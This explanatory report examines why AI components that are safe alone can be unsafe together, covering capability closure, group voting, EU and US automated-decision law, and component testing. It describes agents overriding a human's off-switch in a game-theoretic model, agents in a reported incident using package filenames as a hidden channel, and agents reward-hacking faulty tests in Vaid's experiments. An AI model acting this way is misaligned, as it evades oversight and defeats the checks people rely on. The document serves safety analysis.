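The central theorem needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Capability *f* is forbidden, and a set counts as safe if its closure doesn't contain *f*. The sets {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are each safe because the rule needs both capabilities. When the two sets are joined, the rule applies and the system reaches *f*.

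For example, *u*₁ could be the password to a bank account, *u*₂ the code that the bank texts to the customer, and *f* a transfer. A program that can read the password file can't move money alone, and neither can one that reads text messages, but a system with both programs can.

A graph of pairwise links cannot represent this. Each arrow in such a graph means that one capability is enough to get another, so any path to the transfer has to start at the password or at the code. If the combined system can reach the transfer in such a graph, one of the two programs could already reach it alone. Including an arrow from the password to the transfer wrongly implies that the password is enough, and leaving it out wrongly implies that the transfer is impossible. Adding a point called "password and code" would require a rule that this point needs both, which is the same rule the hypergraph uses.

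The theorem limits what an assessor can infer from verdicts alone. If she knows only that each program passed its safety test, she cannot tell whether the pair is safe, much as an auditor with three "pass" verdicts could not tell whether a hiring cascade was fair. She can see the danger immediately if she also knows what each program can do and how the bank authorises transfers.

### The closure of the refund desk

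Spera applies closure to forbidden capabilities, not to human decisions. As an illustration, this report adapts it to autonomy. A pipeline counts as autonomous for a given case if it can reach the payment from a starting set that contains no person.

Take a complaint that will score 0.85. The payment tool needs an order number, credentials for the card network and an approval.

| Rule | Preconditions | Result |
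|---|---|---|
| Read | Complaint | Order number |
| Score | Complaint, order number | High score |
| Approve (human version) | High score, clerk | Approval |
| Approve (automatic version) | High score | Approval |
| Pay | Order number, credentials, approval | Payment |

Each desk has one of the two approval rules and all the others. Both start with the complaint and the credentials, but without the clerk.

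| Round | Human approver | Automatic approver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the order number | Adds the order number |
| 2 | Adds the high score | Adds the high score |
| 3 | Adds nothing, so the closure is complete | Adds the approval |
| 4 | – | Adds the payment |

Only the desk with the automatic approver has the payment in its closure. If the clerk is in the starting set, the other desk also reaches the payment in round 4, so that desk works but can't pay without her. This is the three-node counterexample with three preconditions instead of two. A payment tool with an order number and credentials can't pay until it has an approval, and a program that issues approvals can't pay because it has no credentials.

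The calculation also detects human checkpoints that can be bypassed. At the desk where unanswered cases pay out after an hour, the clerk's rule is still in place, but a second rule turns a high score and an hour of silence into an approval. Silence requires no human action, so it belongs in the starting set, and the closure then contains the payment. The assessor therefore has to show that every route to the payment passes through a human approver, not just that the pipeline includes one.

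This calculation takes little computing power for systems of this kind. Spera's algorithm counts the missing preconditions for each rule, lowers the count whenever one of them appears, and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. A company with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four preconditions would need roughly 21,000 elementary steps, which take a laptop a fraction of a second, so the assessor can rerun the calculation whenever a rule changes. The components and rules together can therefore determine whether a pipeline can act without a person, even though labels do not.

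Closure shows what can happen but not how often. Running it once for each case would show the assessor what share of outcomes can take effect without a clerk. But the result is the same whether the clerk approves everything within two seconds or reads every letter, so someone still has to measure responsiveness.

### What the method requires

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew about the phenomenon behind the three-node counterexample. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an earlier result by McCullough that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. The counterexample is useful because it refutes a general claim with a deliberately simple construction, but it does not show how often safe components become unsafe together.

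In the same paper, Spera examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks for agents that use tools, and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). A joint dependency means that a step needed several earlier results at once, as a travel itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel booking. Pairwise graphs would therefore misdescribe a large share of these tasks, but most such steps are presumably harmless, and the figure doesn't measure how many tasks were unsafe. It also depends on an automated labelling rule, and checks on two further benchmarks were still pending.

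To use closure, the assessor needs a complete list of rules that stays the same while the system runs. This requirement is hard to meet when agents can find their own ways to communicate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used filenames in a package manager as a hidden message board. A closure computed from the declared connections would have omitted that channel.

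The method also assumes that a capability, once reached, remains available. This is reasonable for a password but not for a permission that expires after one use. If a clerk's click approves a single refund, the closure contains "approval" and "payment", just as it would if her click had also unlocked the next hundred refunds. An assessor would have to give each refund its own approval node to tell the two cases apart.

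Two of the paper's other theorems seem to be wrong. One is that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. In the three-node example, adding *u*₂ to an empty set gains one capability, but adding it to {*u*₁} gains two, *u*₂ and *f*. The other is that testing whether a set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean there is probably no fast general method. A set is minimally unsafe if it reaches something forbidden but stops doing so when any one member is removed. Testing a set of ten capabilities needs at most eleven closures, one for the whole set and one with each member left out. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take much longer. If a payment needs ten things and each has two possible sources, there are 1,024 sets to list.

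Neither mistake affects the counterexample or the closure algorithm, which readers can check by hand. Spera works for Minerva CQ, an AI vendor, and a provisional patent covers the method. This commercial interest does not affect the three-line proof, but it is a reason to want independent tests of how well the method works in real deployments.

### Three judges and two verdicts

A pipeline's connection rules can also combine opinions. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

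| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly. The defendant wins by two to one if the court votes directly on liability, but he loses if it votes on each of the two issues and applies the law to the results. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Predicting the court's decision requires knowing both the judges' opinions and the voting procedure, which belongs to no single judge.

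In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each condition has a majority of two to one, so if the group votes on the conditions, it will give up the money. The same could happen at an online shop that asks three models whether an item is faulty, under warranty and undamaged by the customer. If the shop pays whenever each condition has a majority, it may pay a refund that all three models would have refused if asked to decide.

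Changing the voting method doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit prove that a procedure can't always produce complete and logically consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of rational individual judgments and treats all members and all propositions alike. Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. Voting on the separate issues gives some propositions priority over others, and appointing a chair with the final word gives one member more weight. A court could also require more than two-thirds support for every statement, which with three judges means unanimity. This rule would prevent contradictions, but the court would reach no decision on any issue in the contract case.

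The theorem concerns what a group can achieve. It does not limit what an observer can predict, since anyone with the table and the voting procedure can work out the verdict in seconds. List and Pettit later used results of this kind to argue that the agency of a group is not reducible to the agency of its members. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects that step, arguing that it relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. An assessor of the refund desk does not need to settle this dispute, because both sides can accept that the same three opinions lead to different outcomes under different procedures.

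### Agents that would wait if they were alone

Unlike judges and scoring models, agents that anticipate one another may change their answers because of how those answers will be combined. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study whether corrigibility (allowing human oversight and correction) carries over from single agents to groups.

They build on an earlier model with one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much the person will value the action, so waiting can help because the person will tend to block a bad action. But the person sometimes makes mistakes, so waiting can also lead to a worse result. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is,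 the agent waits whenever |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*. The agent therefore waits over a wider range of *μ* when it is more uncertain or the person is more reliable.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can override the manager's off-switch and launch its campaign, ask her, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with *σ* and *β* both equal to 1. The first agent's expected results are as follows.

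| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Each agent counts as corrigible on its own, because it does best by asking the manager if the other scraps its campaign. But if the second agent launches its campaign, the first does better by launching too, because if it asked, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way about the first. The only stable outcome, where neither agent could do better by changing its own choice, is that both override the manager.

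Once the second agent launches, the first agent's decision affects the profit only by the difference between running both campaigns and running the second alone, which is 0.4 times the gap between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. Under the threshold formula, the limit for waiting is then 0.32/2, or 0.16, well below the expected difference, so the agent doesn't wait. If the profits of the two campaigns simply added up, the second campaign would cancel out of the comparison, and the first agent would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility always carries over to the group in the additive case, however many agents there are. But a small departure from additivity can be enough to break this. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign waits when the limit is 0.5, but a fixed bonus of 0.15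 for running both campaigns raises its expected contribution to 0.55, and it no longer waits.

These agents were arguably barely corrigible to begin with, since asking beat launching by only 0.01. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with a larger margin, in which the AI systems of two rival nations respond to a cyber threat. A system whose rival has switched off gets 5 by waiting for human approval and 4 by acting. If the rival acts, the system gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. It is stable for both systems to wait, which gives each 6, but it is also stable for both to act, which gives each 3.

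In these models, agents calculate perfectly, choose simultaneously, can't talk to each other and know each other's beliefs. Language models may behave quite differently. The result is still a good reason not to assume that an agent that waits for approval when tested alone will also wait when connected to others. Agrawal and colleagues derive the group's behaviour exactly from the agents' beliefs, the payoffs and the available moves, so the result doesn't show that this behaviour is underivable.

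One of those moves is overriding the manager. If the advertising platform accepted only campaigns she had signed, neither agent could launch without her, whatever it expected the other to do. The danger is greatest where oversight depends on the agent choosing to stop, as when a booking model asks "Shall I book him?" although nothing forces it to ask.

### When even the rules are not enough

The best argument that autonomy follows from neither the components nor the rules comes from agents that can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson construct a simple agent that first has a computer run a harmless program *p* on some input. If *p* finishes, the agent has the computer run a dangerous program *q*. An observer can read every line of *p*, *q* and the agent, and the agent does harm if and only if *p* finishes.

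Computer scientists have known since Turing that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. An algorithm that could predict the danger for all such agents would solve that problem, so no such algorithm exists. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Checking every state is infeasible even for small systems, since 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

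This is a limit on calculation. The components and rules still determine what the agent does, since two identical copies given the same input would do the same thing, but no general method can work out in advance what every such agent will do. Some individual agents are still predictable. For example, if *p* adds two numbers, anyone can see that it will finish.

An assessor of the refund desk may not need to predict what programs the agent will write. If the payment service rejects every request that lacks a clerk's click, the agent can't issue a refund without a clerk, provided that it has no other way to pay and can't produce the click itself. The assessor can't determine what the agent will do, but she can more easily check what the payment service accepts. The weak point is the two conditions on the agent, which depend on other parts of the system.

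### Contracts between components

Engineers have an established method for handling such provisos, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract that pairs an assumption about its surroundings with a guarantee about its own behaviour when the assumption holds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of a refund agent. Its contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about what the shop has authorised, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within that limit. Formally, a component fulfils its contract if it can break the guarantee only when the assumption is false.

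Three contracts would be enough to show that a person approves every payment at the refund desk.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Only the approval service can issue approvals, and no other program holds the card credentials | It pays only with a valid approval |
| Approval service | Only people can use clerks' accounts | It approves only after a click from a clerk's account |
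| Login system | Clerks keep their security keys to themselves | Nobody can use a clerk's account without that clerk's key |

Every payment requires an approval, every approval requires a click, and every click requires a key that only a clerk has. The assessor can therefore conclude that every payment requires a clerk, without running the desk or reading any component's code, as long as somebody has verified each contract. Her conclusion about the whole still depends on the assumption about security keys, because no component guarantees it. She must also assume that no other program holds the card credentials, unless she can find a component that enforces this.

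So the defender of labels was partly right to think that the payment tool's label was merely incomplete, because a sufficiently full label does support an inference about the pipeline. But such a label is sufficient mostly because of its assumptions, which describe the other components and the connections between them. A vendor can guarantee what its payment service does with an approval, but only the shop can establish where approvals come from.

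A contract requires much more than an ordinary product description, because its guarantee has to cover every input that the assumption allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The assessor also has to watch for circular assumptions. Suppose the scorer's contract is to check the evidence for each claim if the clerk also checks it, and the clerk's contract is to check it if the scorer does. If neither checks anything, both assumptions are false, so both have kept their contracts, and the shop pays claims that nobody has examined.

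The method works well for conventional software. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool that gives individual functions contracts of this kind and checks them with a formal solver. The paper reports confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including bugs in real device drivers too large for a solver to check all at once.

Contracts are harder to apply to language models because the same input can produce different outputs, and it is difficult to guarantee anything about all of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls adapting contracts to such agents an open challenge and finds no general method for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems from their parts. Xiao and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by placing the guarantee in ordinary software outside the model. Their program doesn't have to predict what the model will do, because it checks each tool call before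 it runs. It can block a refund that has no prior approval or exceeds a set amount, for example. So far it supervises agents against individual contracts, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a first step towards combining contracts.

Even correct proofs about components can miss interactions between them. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist Rushby describes engineers who verify that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C together deliver another. When all three run, a failure in C may disturb the exchange between A and B in a way nobody considered, so the first property fails even though A and B both work correctly. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. Components can also interact without a designed connection, as Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks did.

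Rushby proposes designing the system so that the assumptions hold. Engineers can separate components so that one can't write to another's memory, remove unneeded functions, and shut down any component that breaks its contract. Local proofs would then combine "reasonably safely". At the refund desk, engineers would have to look beyond the four components that the shop thinks of as its refund pipeline. An IT support assistant that can issue replacement security keys isn't one of the four, but if it could issue one to itself, it could also click "approve".

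## How does the law decide which step made the decision?

Many laws protect people against automated decisions, so a court that applies one to a pipeline first has to identify the decision. The best-known example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One such decision, according to the regulation's preamble, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

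An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to give her view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. These special protections don't apply if a human made the decision, so a company whose process has several steps has a reason to describe the automated steps as something other than decisions.

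### Five complications

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify five complications in applying Article 22 to a process with several stages.

A process can give most people human review and others none. Suppose loan officers at a bank read 950 of 1,000 applications, and software refuses the other 50 because their scores are very low. The bank can truthfully say that people decide 95% of its cases, but those 50 applicants still get no human review. A court has to choose whether to judge the process as a whole or each applicant's route through it.

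It may also be unclear which step made the decision. Suppose one program marks a university's entrance test, another sorts the marks into bands, and a third emails an offer to everyone in the top band. The email creates the offer, but the marks and the band boundaries already determined who would get one. *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, older guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advised organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect. That advice doesn't identify a single step here, because changing either the marks or the boundaries would change who gets an offer.

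It is also unclear whether an effect has to happen before it counts as significant. If a letting agent's software checks 200 would-be tenants and turns down six, it could have turned down any of them. Article 22 can be read to mean that all 200 went through a significant automated decision, or that only the six did. On the second reading, the agent can't know who needs protection until the software has run.

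An early step can also rule out an outcome before a person gets to choose. An insurance broker may think hard about which of the three policies on her screen suits a customer, after a pricing program has removed the cheapest policy from the list. Her choice is genuine, but she could not have given the customer the cheapest policy, however carefully she chose.

Finally, focusing on the last step can distract from earlier steps that influence the decision while leaving every outcome open. Suppose a benefits officer reads a language model's one-page summary of a 40-page file. She can still grant or refuse the claim, but if the summary omits a doctor's letter, she may refuse a claim she would otherwise have granted. According to *When is a Decision Automated?*, the UK Home Office once defended a tool for sorting visa applications by saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide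 them". In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool and review it.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2022, noted that the EU's highest court was about to face the problem in a case about a German credit score.

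### A score that banks almost always follow

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its business partners, which made the actual decisions about contracts.

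This defence is the same as the one for the ranker that rejects nobody, and it failed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. The Court considered three conditions.

| Condition in Article 22 | How the Court applied it |
|---|---|
| There is a decision | The term is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability |
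| It rests solely on automated processing | SCHUFA's scoring is automated profiling |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | The lender "draws strongly" on the score |

The bank's actions matter only to the last condition. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that the score played a determining role, so SCHUFA's calculation was the decision. The Court therefore did not need to ask whether anyone at the bank had looked at the file.

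The Court's main reason was that splitting the process between two firms would otherwise leave a gap in legal protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If SCHUFA's score were only preparatory, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information. The bank might owe it to her but generally wouldn't have it, so each firm could refer her to the other.

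German legislation had a similar gap. It allowed companies to use credit scores under certain conditions, and SCHUFA might have relied on it as the legal authorisation that Article 22 requires. But the German court seriously doubted that this would work, partly because the legislation regulated only the use of a score and not its creation.

### The same score at three banks

After the SCHUFA ruling, a component's legal status can depend on what other organisations do with its output. Suppose three banks each get loan applications from 100 people with low credit scores.

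| | Refused | What the bank's staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 97 | Refuse anyone with a low score unless a manager objects |
| Bank B | 60 | Read the applicants' accounts and treat the score as one piece of evidence |
| Bank C | 97 | Read the accounts, and would have refused 95 of the applicants without a score |

The credit company runs the same calculation for all three banks. At bank A it is very probably a decision under Article 22, and at bank B it probably isn't. Bank C is harder to classify because its refusals look just like bank A's, but the score changed the outcome for few of its applicants. A refusal rate alone, like an override rate, can't show whether a bank defers to the score or independently agrees with it.

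A court could distinguish bank A from bank C by comparing applicants just below the cut-off score with similar applicants just above it. If a bank refuses 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, falling below the cut-off changes the outcome for about 75% of applicants near it. The Court of Justice didn't require such a comparison or set a minimum percentage for "strongly". It took the German court's finding about refusals as given.

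*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, under the judgment, a final decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide, as long as an earlier automated step was decisive. On that reading, proving that a loan officer could have approved a loan would not be enough to show that the decision wasn't automated. A court that applied this reading to the Uber drivers' case might treat the fraud flag itself as the decision if reviewers nearly always confirmed it.

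### Exemptions for small tasks

The EU's AI Act instead requires a provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to classify the system before anyone uses it. The act lists certain uses as high-risk, including some in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. These requirements wouldn't apply to the refund desk, however autonomous it was, because refunds for broken kettles aren't on the list.

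Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system does only one of four things. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, prepare for a later assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption.

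The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, narrow these exemptions. Sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for is a narrow procedural task, but ranking documents or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" is not, because it involves a judgement about what matters. A tool may be preparatory if it shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome for a particular claimant.

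Adding a human checkpoint doesn't by itself exempt a system. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so its presence isn't evidence that a system is low-risk. This avoids the problem with Article 22, under which a company can benefit from showing that someone signed off on the result.

If the joint outputs of several AI systems "materially influence an individual decision", the Commission would treat them as one system and classify it as a whole. The rule also covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A part that would be exempt on its own loses that exemption if the whole influences key aspects of a high-risk decision.

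Procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system can keep their exemption if they don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of somebody's case. The rules would probably apply to the hospital group's hiring cascade as follows.

| Component | Sold for use alone | Connected to the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Parser that copies CVs into database fields | Exempt, because it only changes the format of the data | High-risk, because the ranker uses the fields |
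| Ranker | High-risk, because it evaluates applicants | High-risk |
| Assistant that books rooms for interviews | Not high-risk | Not high-risk, because it affects nobody's chances |

The rule changes the result only for the parser, since the ranker would have been high-risk even without it. Changing the parser's result seems right because the parser's mistakes can lower an applicant's rank.

The draft is less clear about agentic systems. Its main passage on combined systems covers them only if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A later passage on exemptions can be read as denying an exemption to any component of an agentic system, whether or not the system's linked actions serve such a purpose. That passage also cites paragraph 72, which is about the difference between people and companies, not agents. If an agentic hiring system used the room-booking assistant, the assistant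 would keep its exemption under the first passage but might lose it under the second.

The Commission does not appear to have published the final guidelines by early December 2026. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission extended it by a month and said it would adopt the guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), published by a law firm, noted that there was no formal timetable. The final guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

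Companies also have more time to comply than they expected. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date.

### Intended use and actual use

The AI Act and the SCHUFA judgment can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Classification under the act depends on the intended purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on what the bank actually does. Suppose a company sells a tool for summarising applicants' letters and consistently tells customers not to use it to select candidates. A clinic ignores this and automatically rejects everyone whose summary doesn't mention a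 nursing certificate. The tool was not high-risk when the company sold it, but the rejections may be automated decisions under Article 22.

Article 25 of the AI Act covers the clinic's case. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. In the Commission's view, a company also can't avoid high-risk classification by putting "not for hiring" in its terms of service while its advertisements show recruiters using the product.

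But some connection rules may be too simple for the act to cover. It applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a line of code that rejects everyone below 60 points is not an AI system by itself. Hildebrandt warned in her review that AI laws would leave gaps if they excluded such fixed decision rules. The Commission's draft partly closes this gap because it considers how the whole system is configured, so the line of code counts together with any learned score that feeds it. If a person enters the points instead, the same code may fall outside the act, even though it rejects just as many people.

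### How much influence is enough

Other laws use different words for how far software must affect a decision before the law applies.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The law now generally allows significant automated decisions with safeguards instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) quotes the new test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

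Under the ICO's older guidance, a person who only supplies data to a system isn't meaningfully involved in the result. By that reasoning, a Polish job counsellor who hurriedly ticked boxes wasn't meaningfully involved in choosing an unemployed person's profile, but one who picked the answers to produce a particular profile arguably was. The ICO began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and the law firm Wiggin reports in *Automated decision-making* that the proposed guidance would define "decision" broadly.

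California's privacy regulations, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They define the second phrase narrowly, as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are close to the conditions that make good review possible, but they don't guarantee it.

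New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to commission a bias audit of any tool they use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this description if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including conclusions reached by people.

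Colorado has the lowest threshold of the five. Its new law applies if software "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that this means the output is more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor. The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier act that had never taken effect. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

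Suppose a clinic in each of these places has 60 applicants for a job. A recruiter reads every file, and the software's score counts for 30 points out of 100 and her interview for the other 70. The tests would probably give different results for this clinic, but largely the same result for the hospital group's 500 applicants whose files nobody read.

| Test | Clinic where the recruiter reads every file | Hospital group's 500 unread files |
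|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely", including a score that others draw on "strongly" | Not covered | Covered |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Not covered | Covered |
| California: "substantially replace" | Not covered | Covered |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Not covered, because the interview counts for more | Covered |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Covered |

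New York City's rule comes closest to a numerical threshold, and it shows why such a threshold is hard to write. If the clinic splits its 70-point interview into four criteria worth 20, 20, 15 and 15 points, the software's 30 points outweigh each of them, and the clinic needs an audit even though the software's influence hasn't changed. An employer that wanted to avoid an audit could merge its criteria.

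Points are also a poor measure of influence. If the recruiter gives everyone between 50 and 55 for the interview while the software's scores range from 0 to 30, the software will determine most of the ranking despite having the smaller weight. A better test would measure how much the recruiter responds to the software's score, but an employer would have to run an experiment to find out. A vague word like "materially" at least lets a court consider such evidence if somebody has it.

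### Splitting a system up

Judging the whole system prevents vendors from easily evading the rules by splitting it up. If each part were judged separately, a vendor could divide a ranker into three products. One would extract skills from CVs, another would count how many of those skills appear in the job advertisement, and the third would sort a list by any number it received. The vendor could describe each as a narrow procedural task, but an employer that bought all three would have a ranker again. The Commission and the Court of Justice both mention circumvention as a reason for their approach. The lawyer Horion told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the draft was a "particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems become more common.

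The software industry group BSA argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the draft would turn the developer of a low-risk component into a high-risk developer because of customers' choices it can't control. It points out that Article 25 already makes the company that puts a system to a high-risk use responsible for it. BSA also objects that "material influence" has no reliable boundary and could extend to an entire business process.

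BSA's complaint about control is fair. A company that sells the same parser to libraries and hospitals may never learn that a hospital connected it to a ranker, and it can't test a combination it doesn't know exists. Credit companies have a milder version of this problem after SCHUFA. They know who buys their scores, but they may not know how often each bank lends to people with low scores.

BSA overstates its case on general-purpose AI, though. It says the draft would make a general-purpose system high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents" every high-risk use, and that no provider could technically do this. The draft is mainly about how the provider presents the system. It requires clear and consistent limits in instructions, contracts and advertising, not a guarantee that every customer will follow them.

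The objection is stronger against making every supplier responsible than against classifying the pipeline as a whole. A regulator could treat the parser and ranker as one high-risk system and still hold only the hospital group responsible for the combination, since the hospital group connected them and chose to stop reading at 100. The draft doesn't clearly separate classification from responsibility. A supplier could reasonably conclude that the duties fall on it from the statement that a component "will still be classified as high-risk" as part of a larger system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the matter.

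Responsibility is harder to assign if nobody built the whole pipeline. The appliedAI Institute describes a recruitment platform with a core product from one vendor, specialist modules from others and the employer's own language-model plug-in. The employer may be the only party that can see all the connections, but it may know very little about how each module works. If the law puts every duty on the employer, the employer will need information that only the suppliers have, just as OQ's bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. A US judge faced a related problem in *Mobley v. Workday* and let a claim proceed against a vendor whose customers make the final hiring decisions.

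Contracts could get credit companies and banks to share some of the missing information with each other. A credit company could require banks to report each year what share of low-scoring applicants they refuse, and agree in return to explain an individual score when a bank's customer asks. The reports would give the company evidence of how strongly each bank relied on the scores, although a bank might not want to collect figures showing that its loan officers almost never disagree with the scores.

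## What do tests of single components miss?

A credit company can test its score thoroughly before any bank uses it, but the test can't show how often a loan officer will disagree with the score. The refund desk's suppliers face the same limit. Suppose the scorer's vendor runs it on 10,000 old complaints that investigators have judged genuine or false. This component evaluation can show how often the scorer is right, which faults it has (perhaps it underrates complaints in broken English) and what it does with any input the vendor tries. If the shop's complaints resemble the old ones, the findings should hold there too.

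The test leaves out everything the shop adds. The vendor doesn't know that a score above 0.8 will trigger a payment, or that one clerk will review a fifth of the payments on a busy afternoon. The test also can't capture feedback, in which a desk's outcomes change its later inputs. Suppose the shop records every paid claim as genuine unless the clerk finds otherwise, then retrains the scorer on those records. If a false claim gets through in March, the scorer is trained to treat it as genuine in June, and similar claims start to score higher.

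Components can also interact badly when each works as its vendor promised. The reader might find the purchase date in 97% of letters and leave it blank in the rest, as its vendor reports. The scorer's vendor tested only complete forms, and the scorer treats a blank date as a recent purchase. When the date is blank, the two together would pay for a kettle that broke after six years. In its guidance *Controlling interactions between components*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York asks developers to identify and manage unsafe interactions even where every component meets its requirements. A version from November 2025 listed the method for demonstrating this as "To be determined".

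### Agents that behaved well alone

An assessor who compared the two vendors' documents might have noticed the problem with blank dates. Language models are harder to assess from documents because other agents' output becomes part of their input and can change what they do.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code that got round a test, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

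| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

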